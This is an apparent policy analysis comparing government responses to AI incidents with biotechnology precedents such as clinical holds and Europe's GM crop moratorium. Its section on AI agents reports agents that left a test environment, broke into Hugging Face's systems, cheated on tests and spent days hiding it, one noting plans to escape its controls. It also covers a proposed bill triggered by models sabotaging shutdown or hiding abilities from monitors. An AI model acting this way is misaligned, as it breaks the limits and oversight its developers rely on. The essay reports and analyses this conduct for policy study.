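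The department relied on export law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the two legal grounds: a 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a section of the Export Administration Regulations. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues had already listed those regulations in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) among the powers the government might use on AI, though they thought full oversight would almost certainly need a new law. Lawyers disagree about whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

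In practice the order worked much like a clinical hold. One agency stopped two named products almost at once, without a vote or a court order, and left Anthropic's other models alone. Fortune (2026) reported that the government relaxed the controls 18 days later.

The main thing missing from the US directive was a specific reason, whereas a sponsor under a clinical hold gets a clearer idea of what to fix. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, but it thought the example it had seen exposed only minor software flaws that other models could also find. When the controls ended, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure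 that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* criticised the lack of published criteria and noted that in February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop contract terms barring their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. This doesn't prove that the June order was a punishment, but an agency that doesn't have to publish its reasons can more easily use such a power against a firm it dislikes.

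A bill from July 2026 would create something closer to a clinical hold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their models. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after any of these events:

- A model sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring system.
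- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage.

A single death like Gelsinger's would fall well short of the bill's threshold for deaths. It also excludes anything that happens during structured testing, whereas clinical holds exist for experiments. The bill's sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. A company that ignored a shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

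In Europe the power belongs mainly to the European Commission. Under the EU AI Act of 2024, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could use these powers from August 2026. National authorities can still act under other laws, as Italy's privacy regulator did in 2023 when it blocked ChatGPT for about a month.

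American states have less power to stop a model. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury. California's 2025 law makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it gives the state no power comparable to a clinical hold. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would override state laws on AI development for three years, Mollenkamp reported.

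| Power | Who holds it | Grounds | How a company gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical hold | FDA | A published list of risks and faults | Corrects the fault; the FDA answers within 30 days |
| June 2026 export order | Commerce Department | National security, with no details in the letter | Worked with the government until it relaxed the controls |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Department of Homeland Security | One of the listed events | Appeals to the department within 48 hours, or to a court within 60 days |
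| EU AI Act | European Commission | A breach of the Act or a serious systemic risk | Offers binding commitments, or goes to court |

All three AI powers require an official to act, so a new model goes on sale if officials do nothing. A new GM crop stayed off the European market when officials did nothing. The EU AI Act requires no vote before a release, so a group of governments could not block new models the way five governments blocked new GM crops.

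American practice may be moving towards the European GM system. On 26 June 2026, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It received approval for a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of another export order makes the "voluntary" review compulsory in practice. The think tank is a firm critic of the administration, but the free-market R Street Institute made much the same complaint. The government finished its rules for the review in August but had not published them by 13 October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). If developers get used to waiting for approval, officials could delay a model by not answering, and nobody would have to take responsibility for a ban.

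### Users, investors and China

European shoppers lost almost nothing when the EU stopped approving GM crops, but AI users would notice a stop immediately. Anthropic, for example, described Fable as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The public would lose fairly little if a government stopped one company's AI models, because users can usually switch to a rival. If it stopped every company's models, users would have no substitute. In the biotechnology cases, regulators allowed the most exceptions where patients had no other treatment.

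A government could also copy the European moratorium by stopping only new models. Users would keep the models they already had. They would miss out on better ones, but few people campaign for a product they have never used. Most of the immediate cost would fall on developers, chip makers, the companies building data centres, and their investors.

Those groups have far more at stake than the seed companies did, and they have allies in government. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by praising investment in AI and rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". Other businesses are also coming to rely on the models. The Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether operators could move to a backup or an earlier version. In this respect AI looks more like GM crops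 in America, where many farmers already relied on them, than GM crops in Europe.

The American government sees AI as a contest with China, whereas Europe's governments did not treat GM maize as a matter of national security. Opponents of AI regulation say that China will not restrain itself, so any American limit puts the United States at a disadvantage. Writers in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, call this a fallacy. Whether or not the argument is correct, it gives a president a strong reason to avoid a long general freeze.

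The same rivalry makes narrow restrictions more likely. The June order was an export control aimed at foreigners. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued another rule, on customers who use advanced American chips remotely through data centres in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

### Recalling a model and tracing a harm

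An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can withdraw the model faster than a food company could recall taco shells made with GM corn. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that developers cannot recall such a model and that users can remove its safeguards by training it further (fine-tuning).

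Governments can still act before a model's weights are published or against companies that host the model, but they have few ways to reach copies on private computers. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a model as a hosted service or something similar, so it seems to miss developers that only publish weights. The administration's unpublished review rules state that they do not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

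Some of the leading open models are Chinese, which adds another difficulty. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table". Lawfare reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

Investigators may also struggle to decide which AI model caused a harm, although they traced Gelsinger's death to one infusion from one laboratory. Often one company trains a general-purpose model, another fine-tunes it, and a third builds it into a product. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a court could not cleanly separate the finished system into its original parts to assign responsibility. They add that the law rarely blames the maker of a general tool for harms it could not foresee, and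 that telephone makers are not liable for crimes planned by phone.

The problem is smaller when the developer hosts the model, because the developer can keep records. Anthropic required customer data for Fable to be stored for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a system for reporting harms after release, much like the one for drugs. Gene therapy shows that such a system needs enforcement, since most researchers ignored the NIH's reporting rule.

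### A study of the GM protests as a guide to pausing AI

In 2023 a researcher who had taken part in several AI protests studied the European campaign against GM crops to find out whether protest could lead the United States to pause AI on its own. The researcher spent 70 to 80 hours on the GM literature and another ten on research into social movements, and surveyed six historians. The researcher was fairly confident about the history but less so about the lessons for AI, partly because there was little research on AI protest groups.

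The study found several reasons for optimism about winning an AI pause. Small GM protests had attracted a lot of press coverage, and AI protests seemed to do the same. Polls showed that more than half of Americans would support some kind of pause. The biotechnology industry had probably lobbied harder than AI companies were, and it still lost in Europe. However, the GM campaigners had Green ministers in government, while AI protesters had no clear political allies. The researcher concluded that a pause would be hard to win in the short run, and that much depended on whether a shocking event turned the public against AI.

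The study reports that opposition to GM food in France rose from 46 to 65 per cent between 1996 and 1999. Those numbers match Gaskell's, which exaggerate the shift in the whole population because they count only people who had taken a side.

Some of the study's premises about AI no longer hold, and its claim about lobbying was already doubtful in 2023. By the study's figures, technology firms spent $70 million on lobbying in the United States in 2021, about three times biotechnology companies' annual average from 1998 to 2003, though only part of that money concerned AI. The researcher expected AI lobbying to grow, and many companies can now act together, as they did in the letter defending open models.

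AI protesters also have more potential allies. Members of both parties have sponsored a bill to let the government shut models down. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process. As far as I know, no GM seed company asked for anything similar. These potential allies want the government to be able to stop dangerous models, which is narrower than the pause the study considered, but the politics have still changed a lot since 2023.

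The study probably underestimated pressure from customers. It argued that boycotts would not work because AI firms offered many models free and were not chasing short-term profit. Developers now sell to large businesses. The consultancy TCS, for example, plans to give Anthropic's Claude models to 50,000 employees. Such buyers could drop a supplier after a scandal as quickly as supermarkets dropped GM ingredients, without waiting for a regulator.

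The evidence on public distrust is mixed. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 48 per cent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 per cent were optimistic or excited. The Center for American Progress wrote in 2026 that distrust was growing and increasingly took the form of anger at data centres. But distrust may not affect how people vote. In one survey the GM researcher cites, fewer than 0.5 per cent of Americans called AI the most important political issue. Medicare and Social Security scored just as low, so the question may be a poor measure of how much people care about an issue.

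### Why rules tied to a technique age badly

Officials who wanted to freeze part of AI after a disaster would have to define that part. The easiest definitions to write are technical, such as those based on the computing power used to train a model. Wang and colleagues warn against relying on technical definitions and use the EU's GMO law as an example. They write that seed producers responded to the law by turning to mutagenesis, an older technique that the law exempts and that may be no safer than genetic modification.

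The law probably encouraged this change but wasn't its only cause, since breeders had used mutagenesis for decades. Gene editing provides stronger evidence. A court ruling put edited plants under the same law in 2018, and the EU took almost eight years to change it.

AI rules already have similar weaknesses. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers keep getting the same abilities from less computing, so a dangerous model could fall below that threshold. The Kill Switch Act covers systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. As computing gets cheaper, an equally powerful system could fall outside the definition, although the department would have to update it every year. A rule based only on computing power could also cover a harmless climate model.

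Wang and colleagues would instead regulate what people use AI for and the harm it does, with technical limits as a last resort when the risk is severe and plausible, other rules would not work, and the benefits outweigh the costs. There is a good argument for such limits in an emergency, because officials can measure computing power before anyone is hurt. Bommasani and colleagues recommend including a way to change or replace thresholds. An expiry date, which none of the biotechnology freezes had, would also help.

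### Drug trials and food supplies

The AI systems most like drug trials are those built for one task. A program that ranks job applicants has a known purpose, developer and buyer. Testers can compare its results with real outcomes, and a regulator could stop it without affecting anyone else. The limited release of GPT-5.6 also resembled a trial, because a small group of partners used it first and the government knew who they were.

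General-purpose models inside other companies' products resemble GM ingredients in food more than they resemble gene therapy. A customer may not know that a bank's help desk uses AI, much as European shoppers in 1996 did not know which foods contained GM soya. Regulators would have to find every product using a faulty model before they could remove it, and copies of an open-weight model could be almost anywhere. Europe's labelling and tracing rules are a more useful precedent here than the clinical hold, although they took five years to introduce.

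A popular chatbot that one company hosts falls between gene therapy and GM crops. It has as many users as a common food, but its developer can withdraw it everywhere in a day, as Anthropic did in June.

Models that a company uses only inside its own laboratories fit neither the gene therapy pattern nor the GM crop pattern. They have no customers who could complain, and the Kill Switch Act would seem not to cover them, because it applies to technology that a company makes available to others. The closest parallel is the recombinant DNA research of the 1970s. The NIH could set rules for that work because it paid for much of it, but governments do not have that control over privately funded AI companies.

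## What have AI incidents done to policy so far?

By early December 2026, AI incidents had led one American robotaxi company to lose its driverless permits and at least 11 states to regulate chatbots. The incidents that alarmed politicians most, in which AI systems broke into other organisations' computers, had led to hearings, investigations and bills, but Congress had passed no law in response. No government had responded to any of these incidents by stopping a whole kind of AI product, as the EU did with new GM crops.

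### The Cruise robotaxi accident

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the collision and pulled the taxi over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a safety driver, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the taxi first stopped, before the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. In January 2024 Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, but that a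 poor internet connection had probably kept the regulators from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise had described the dragging aloud.

Cruise's suspension resembles what happened at Penn after Jesse Gelsinger's death. In both cases the regulator could act quickly because it already had the power to stop the activity, and it accused the organisation of misleading it. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits after 22 days, while the FDA took four months to extend its hold from Gelsinger's trial to the whole institute. Later penalties in both cases were for false or missing information. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

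As at Penn, the parent organisation made a conditional stop permanent. Cruise halted its driverless service in other states two days after the suspension, and its chief executive resigned in November 2023. In December 2024 General Motors (GM), which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis. GM blamed the cost and growing competition. The suspension contributed to both, because Cruise lost more than a year while a rival expanded.

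Cruise's rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, kept its permits throughout. It opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, and by April 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week across several cities. The DMV had treated the accident as Cruise's fault, and there is no sign that the accident slowed Waymo's growth.

### Deaths after chatbot conversations

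Companion chatbots are AI programs that imitate a continuing relationship with the user, partly by remembering earlier conversations. In November 2023 Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide after heavy use of one such service, Character.AI. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida and also a heavy user, died in February 2024, and his mother sued the company that October. Peralta's family sued in September 2025. Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, was also a defendant. The two companies agreed in January 2026 to settle both cases on sealed terms, according to Intelligibberish's *States Are Racing to Regulate AI Chatbots for Minors After Teen Suicides* (2026). The settlements do not establish whether the chatbot caused either death.

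Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and OpenAI denied that its chatbot had caused his death.

It is harder to attribute a suicide to a chatbot than it was to attribute Gelsinger's death to gene therapy, because he died within days of a single infusion. A suicide usually has several causes, and no test can show how much a chatbot contributed. But the conversations were saved as text, so parents could show lawmakers and reporters exactly what the chatbot had written to their child. The transcripts don't prove causation, but they probably had more political influence than proof would have.

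New York passed the first companion chatbot law in May 2025, and it took effect that November. California passed its own in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Intelligibberish, California's law was the first with protections specifically for minors. Its main terms require operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, have a plan for users in a mental health crisis, and give minors extra protection, such as regular breaks and a block on sexual content (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

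Other states followed quickly. Eichen and Leong's *chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (2026) reports that 11 states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026 and that a twelfth bill was on the desk of Hawaii's governor. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve but names the same 11. Laws passed in Republican states, including Idaho and Nebraska, and in Democratic ones, including Oregon and Washington. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill.

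According to MultiState, the laws all require operators to remind users that they are talking to an AI, usually every three hours, and to refer users who mention suicide to a crisis service. Most exempt customer service tools, business software and video game characters.

Two later laws went further:

- **California**, on 10 September 2026, passed a law named after Adam Raine. It limits how long minors may talk to a chatbot and requires the operator to alert parents if the system detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Companies that fail to act could face legal liability.
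- **New York**, on 28 October, banned a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to anyone under 18. They include claiming to be a real person and encouraging secrecy. The state attorney general can sue, and the penalties could include damages or shutting the chatbot down, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

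Among these laws, New York's shutdown penalty comes closest to a clinical hold, but the attorney general has to sue first. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told ABC News that several of the banned categories were vague, which could make the law hard to enforce.

Eight states also sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults in breach of consumer protection laws.

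These laws change how a product works without taking it off the market. They resemble the FDA's terms for restarting gene therapy trials in 2003, which were mostly warnings and monitoring. The repeated reminder also resembles Europe's GM label, because people learn what they are using and decide for themselves. Companies can accept this kind of rule easily. OpenAI supported the California law named after Raine, even though his parents were suing it.

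### AI agents in other companies' systems

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a long task with little supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had left their test environment during a security evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts a large public library of AI models.

Chris Painter, who runs the nonprofit evaluator METR, gave the Senate the most detailed public account of the breach (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He said OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents, and roughly 700 of them took part. The agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide it, and Painter described the breach as an offshoot of that larger effort.

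Anthropic's agents had also entered three other companies' systems during security tests, according to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. Anthropic explained in its review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

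No one has reported an injury from any of these breaches. They were unusually easy to attribute because the companies identified their own agents. The incidents came close to Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because the public and policymakers learned of the Hugging Face breach at almost the same time and it showed that much worse harm was possible.

The official response was quick and mostly had no legal force:

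| Date in 2026 | Response | Legal effect by early December |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Kill Switch Act in the House | None, still a bill |
| 4 August | 15 state attorneys general tell OpenAI to keep its records | Preserves evidence for possible cases |
| 10 August | House Democrats write to OpenAI and Anthropic | None |
| 10 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry | None |
| September | Bill to ban superintelligence | None, still a bill |
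| 18 September | California's governor orders a review of AI safety law | Binds state agencies only |
| 29 September | Six AI companies sign a White House accord | None, voluntary |
| 29 September | A nonprofit sues OpenAI over the breach | No ruling reported |
| 30 September | Senate hearing on "rogue AI" | None |
| 18 November | California publishes its recommendations | None until lawmakers act |

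### The inquiry into OpenAI

Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, made much the same complaint about OpenAI that the FDA had made about Penn. He accused the company in his letter of leaving important details out of its report on the breach (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He also said that the outside investigators, from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, had seen too little of what led to the attack. *OpenAI faces Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) calls their work incomplete and limited in scope. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

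The charge may be unfair, since OpenAI disclosed the breach itself and let outsiders examine part of it, whereas Penn's institute did not volunteer its violations. But the FDA could send inspectors to read Penn's records and then stop its trials, while Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and a request for documents. Liu reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to appear at the hearing on 30 September.

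The inspection at Penn turned a narrow hold into a broad one. Something similar might have happened to OpenAI if a regulator had been able to inspect it. According to Stanciuc, Reuters reported that monitoring systems had been switched off during some of OpenAI's earlier tests. An inspector would probably have asked what else had gone unmonitored.

State officials have somewhat stronger tools. The 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to keep everything connected with the breach, including notes that one of its agents had written to itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama's attorney general went further and subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had broken consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*).

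Senators spent much of the hearing on liability and China. Hawley wanted companies to pay for any damage their agents do. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought existing law might already cover the breach but expected many confusing cases. He added that criminal laws traditionally require proof of human intent, which is difficult to establish when an autonomous system does the damage. Joni Ernst, a Republican, argued that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China, which censors the internet heavily, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

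Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents never become public. Gene therapy had a similar problem in 1999, when most reports of serious harm in adenovirus trials had never reached the NIH.

### The White House and the bills

The Trump administration responded by asking companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September, the day before the hearing, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump also signed an executive order that day making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred name for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order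 rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, may turn out to be more important. At the end of September a spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). The agency gave no details. The investigation's focus on consumers fits the chatbot deaths at least as well as the Hugging Face breach.

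Members of Congress have proposed three main bills. One of them, the Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown. It appeared days after OpenAI's disclosure (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). The bill might not have covered the incident its sponsors were responding to, because it exempts structured testing and the Hugging Face breach began in a test.

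In September Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. The bill would create national standards for finding, monitoring and shutting down dangerous AI agents on government and company networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). Such standards are closer to network security than to control over AI developers.

The third bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is much broader. It would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has written safety rules, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The condition for ending the pause looks a lot like the one that kept Europe's GM moratorium going for years. Even if companies made their models safer, they would have to wait for the government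 to set up a regulator and for the regulator to finish its rules.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September and set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Unlike the biotechnology freezes, this waiting period would have a fixed length, so nobody would need to agree on when to end it.

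### What had become binding by December 2026

The agent incidents had produced almost no binding rules, though California came closest to an exception. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required an AI kill switch. In September 2026, in response to the breaches and growing public alarm, he ordered state agencies to work out how to require one (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He also suggested a special session of the legislature.

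The agencies reported on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they recommended that the state:

- set baseline safety standards for all AI developers
- require independent testing throughout training, development and use
- have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

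The legislature would have to pass these proposals. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor will probably make the decision.

Newsom did sign two related laws. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and the other creates a state register of AI auditors, but neither gives California the power to stop a model. Both bills date from 2025, before the breaches, so they fit Kingdon's idea that a crisis mostly helps proposals that are already waiting.

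The only federal restriction that had taken frontier models out of use was the Commerce Department's export order of June 2026, which came a month before the Hugging Face breach was disclosed. According to Solender and Curi, the breach led OpenAI to slow the release of one of its models, but this was the company's own decision.

The courts could still impose a restriction. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the nonprofit that sued OpenAI in September, wants a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, Liu reported. It is not asking for money. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". An injunction would apply to only one company and mostly prohibit what is already illegal, but breaking it would put OpenAI in contempt of court.

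The midterm elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for federal AI law but did not change the law. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. But Trump can veto any bill, and he has called the push for a slowdown a "conspiracy", according to Kuang. Congress also did little in 2024 when a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards, ABC News reported.

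### Whether a named victim brings law faster

So far, harms to an identifiable person have led to more binding rules than the agent breaches have. It is less clear whether they did so faster.

| Incident | Harm | Attribution | First binding restriction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gelsinger, 1999 | One death | Clear | Hold on his trial | Days |
| Cruise, 2023 | One serious injury | Shared with a human driver | Suspension of one firm's permits | 22 days |
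| Chatbot deaths, from 2023 | Several deaths | Disputed | New York's first chatbot law | About seven months after the first lawsuit |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | A company's systems breached | Admitted by OpenAI | None by 5 December | More than four months so far |

The two fastest responses needed no new law, because the FDA and the DMV could each stop an activity that already required their permission. Both did so within weeks. Most AI models don't require such permission, so politicians who want to restrict them have to pass a law first. Whether an activity already required permission probably explains more of the differences in the table than whether the incident had a named victim.

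The fair comparison is therefore between the chatbot deaths and the Hugging Face breach, which is much more recent. Proposals came faster after the breach. Four months after Setzer's mother sued, no state had passed a companion chatbot law, and California had only a bill. Within four months of OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had several bills and California had a set of recommendations.

California also dealt with the broader risk first. It passed its law on frontier models in September 2025, about two weeks before its first chatbot law. The frontier law deals with catastrophic risks that had not killed anyone. Both laws were fairly weak.

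The chatbot laws also had advantages that did not depend on the victims. States can regulate consumer products without waiting for Congress, the required changes were cheap, and a major developer supported some of them. A shutdown power would cost AI companies much more. It would also face the objection about China, which nobody seriously raises against requiring chatbots to remind teenagers that they are not talking to a person.

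Even so, the victims' stories probably influenced lawmakers. California's named a bill after one victim, and Idaho and New York seem unlikely to have passed such similar laws in the same year without stories that parents in both states could recognise. But laws written this way tend to cover only the kind of harm that prompted them. None of the companion chatbot laws would have applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

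## How can the response to a serious AI disaster be forecast?

No AI accident is known to have killed dozens of people at once or cut off a city's electricity, so forecasts of how governments would respond to such an accident have to draw on smaller incidents, older technologies and other people's guesses. Some writers on AI risk expect a disaster to stop most AI research, while others think it could make governments build AI faster.

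### Would a disaster stop AI research?

In writing on AI risk, a warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes people take larger AI dangers seriously. The boldest prediction about warning shots comes from lc (2022), in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. Others had argued that governments would ignore an AI disaster because they did so little to prevent another pandemic after COVID-19. lc replied that a pandemic has no obvious culprit, whereas an AI disaster would give the public, the press and politicians a company to blame. lc thought a better comparison was the Three Mile Island accident, which killed nobody but led to rules that made new American reactors uneconomic. In the comments, lc predicted that the company responsible would at least close its AI research and that the United States would set up an AI regulator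 like the FDA.

Rob Bensinger, another writer on AI risk, called the post's title "too confident". He thought a disaster might either delay very powerful AI or bring it sooner. He was more confident that no single event would make a society that was handling AI badly start handling it well, and lc agreed with him on that.

Other commenters raised more specific problems:

- Donald Hobson imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city after an AI hacked its controls. Experts might blame the AI, human hackers, terrorists or poor security, and the news would move on before they agreed.
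- A commenter called TekhneMakre thought AI would be hard to ban, because anyone can buy the chips, copy the code and learn the skills at home.
- A commenter called Bucky expected a large disaster to bring strong regulation but worried that a small one would not.

The biotechnology cases support lc's prediction about the company responsible. Officials acted quickly against Penn's institute and the makers of StarLink maize once they could identify them as responsible. The cases give much less support to lc's prediction about the whole field. The FDA's holds after Jesse Gelsinger's death probably covered fewer than one in ten gene therapy applications, and American farmers kept planting other GM maize after StarLink. Three Mile Island is also a weaker example than lc suggests, because reactor orders were already falling before the accident.

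Bucky's worry fits the AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which has led to almost no binding rules. But gene therapy is a counterexample, since a single death stopped trials. Hobson's scenario resembles the unresolved debate over COVID-19's origin.

No government in either biotechnology case responded to an accident by speeding up the technology, but neither the United States nor Europe saw gene therapy or GM maize as a race against a rival. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book on the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), describes how a disaster could speed up AI development. It argues that a superintelligence would not make clumsy mistakes, so any disaster that people survived would come from a weaker AI. If a terrorist used such an AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that they had to hurry to build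 better defences against pandemics.

### Disasters that do not work as warnings

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think hoping for warning shots is both mistaken and callous. They argue that people will see a disaster as a warning about AI only if they already understand why AI might be dangerous. Suppose an AI system killed thousands of intensive-care patients by mismanaging their machines. One hospital might blame a power failure and another a software update, while some families might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

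Political division makes this worse. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that political groups now get such different news that they may no longer be able to hear a warning as they once did.

The European campaign against GM food suggests that it helps campaigners to prepare their arguments before a crisis. Environmental groups had been arguing against GM food since the 1980s, so when mad cow disease undermined public trust in official assurances, they could readily explain why GM food might be next. But preparation may not be enough. American campaigners publicised the StarLink contamination well and still won no general restrictions on GM food.

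People who want to halt the most advanced AI development have listed what a disaster would need in order to bring that about. It would have to be vivid, sudden and surprising, and happen while there was still time to act. People would have to blame AI for it and turn their anger against further AI development, and someone would need to have a workable policy ready. Each of the disasters usually suggested would have trouble meeting at least one of these conditions.

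| Disaster | What would help | What would get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic started with AI's help | Sudden, frightening and deadly | Nobody may be able to show that AI helped, and doctors would want more AI to fight the disease |
| Military or police robots | Shocking footage | The robots arrive gradually, armies like machines that take casualties in place of soldiers, and anger may fall on the police or the robot's maker |
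| Cyberattack on power, water or fuel | Disrupts daily life, and investigators can often detect AI's role | People already expect cyberattacks, officials may want more AI for defence, and a hostile state may get the blame |

The response to a disaster seems to depend more on the disruption than on the technical damage. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. The hackers never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, drivers queued for petrol and the White House stepped in. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside the country remember it.

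Europe's freeze on GM crops would fail most of the tests on the halt advocates' list, since it followed no sudden disaster and had no proven culprit. The list can help predict which events will lead to restrictions, but it would not predict a freeze that grows out of general distrust.

The Option Space studied when warning shots lead to international agreements. It found five conditions that usually need to be in place beforehand or at the time:

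- an established international body with technical expertise
- clear evidence of the cause
- harm that crosses borders
- governments whose interests point the same way
- a solution that countries can adopt quickly

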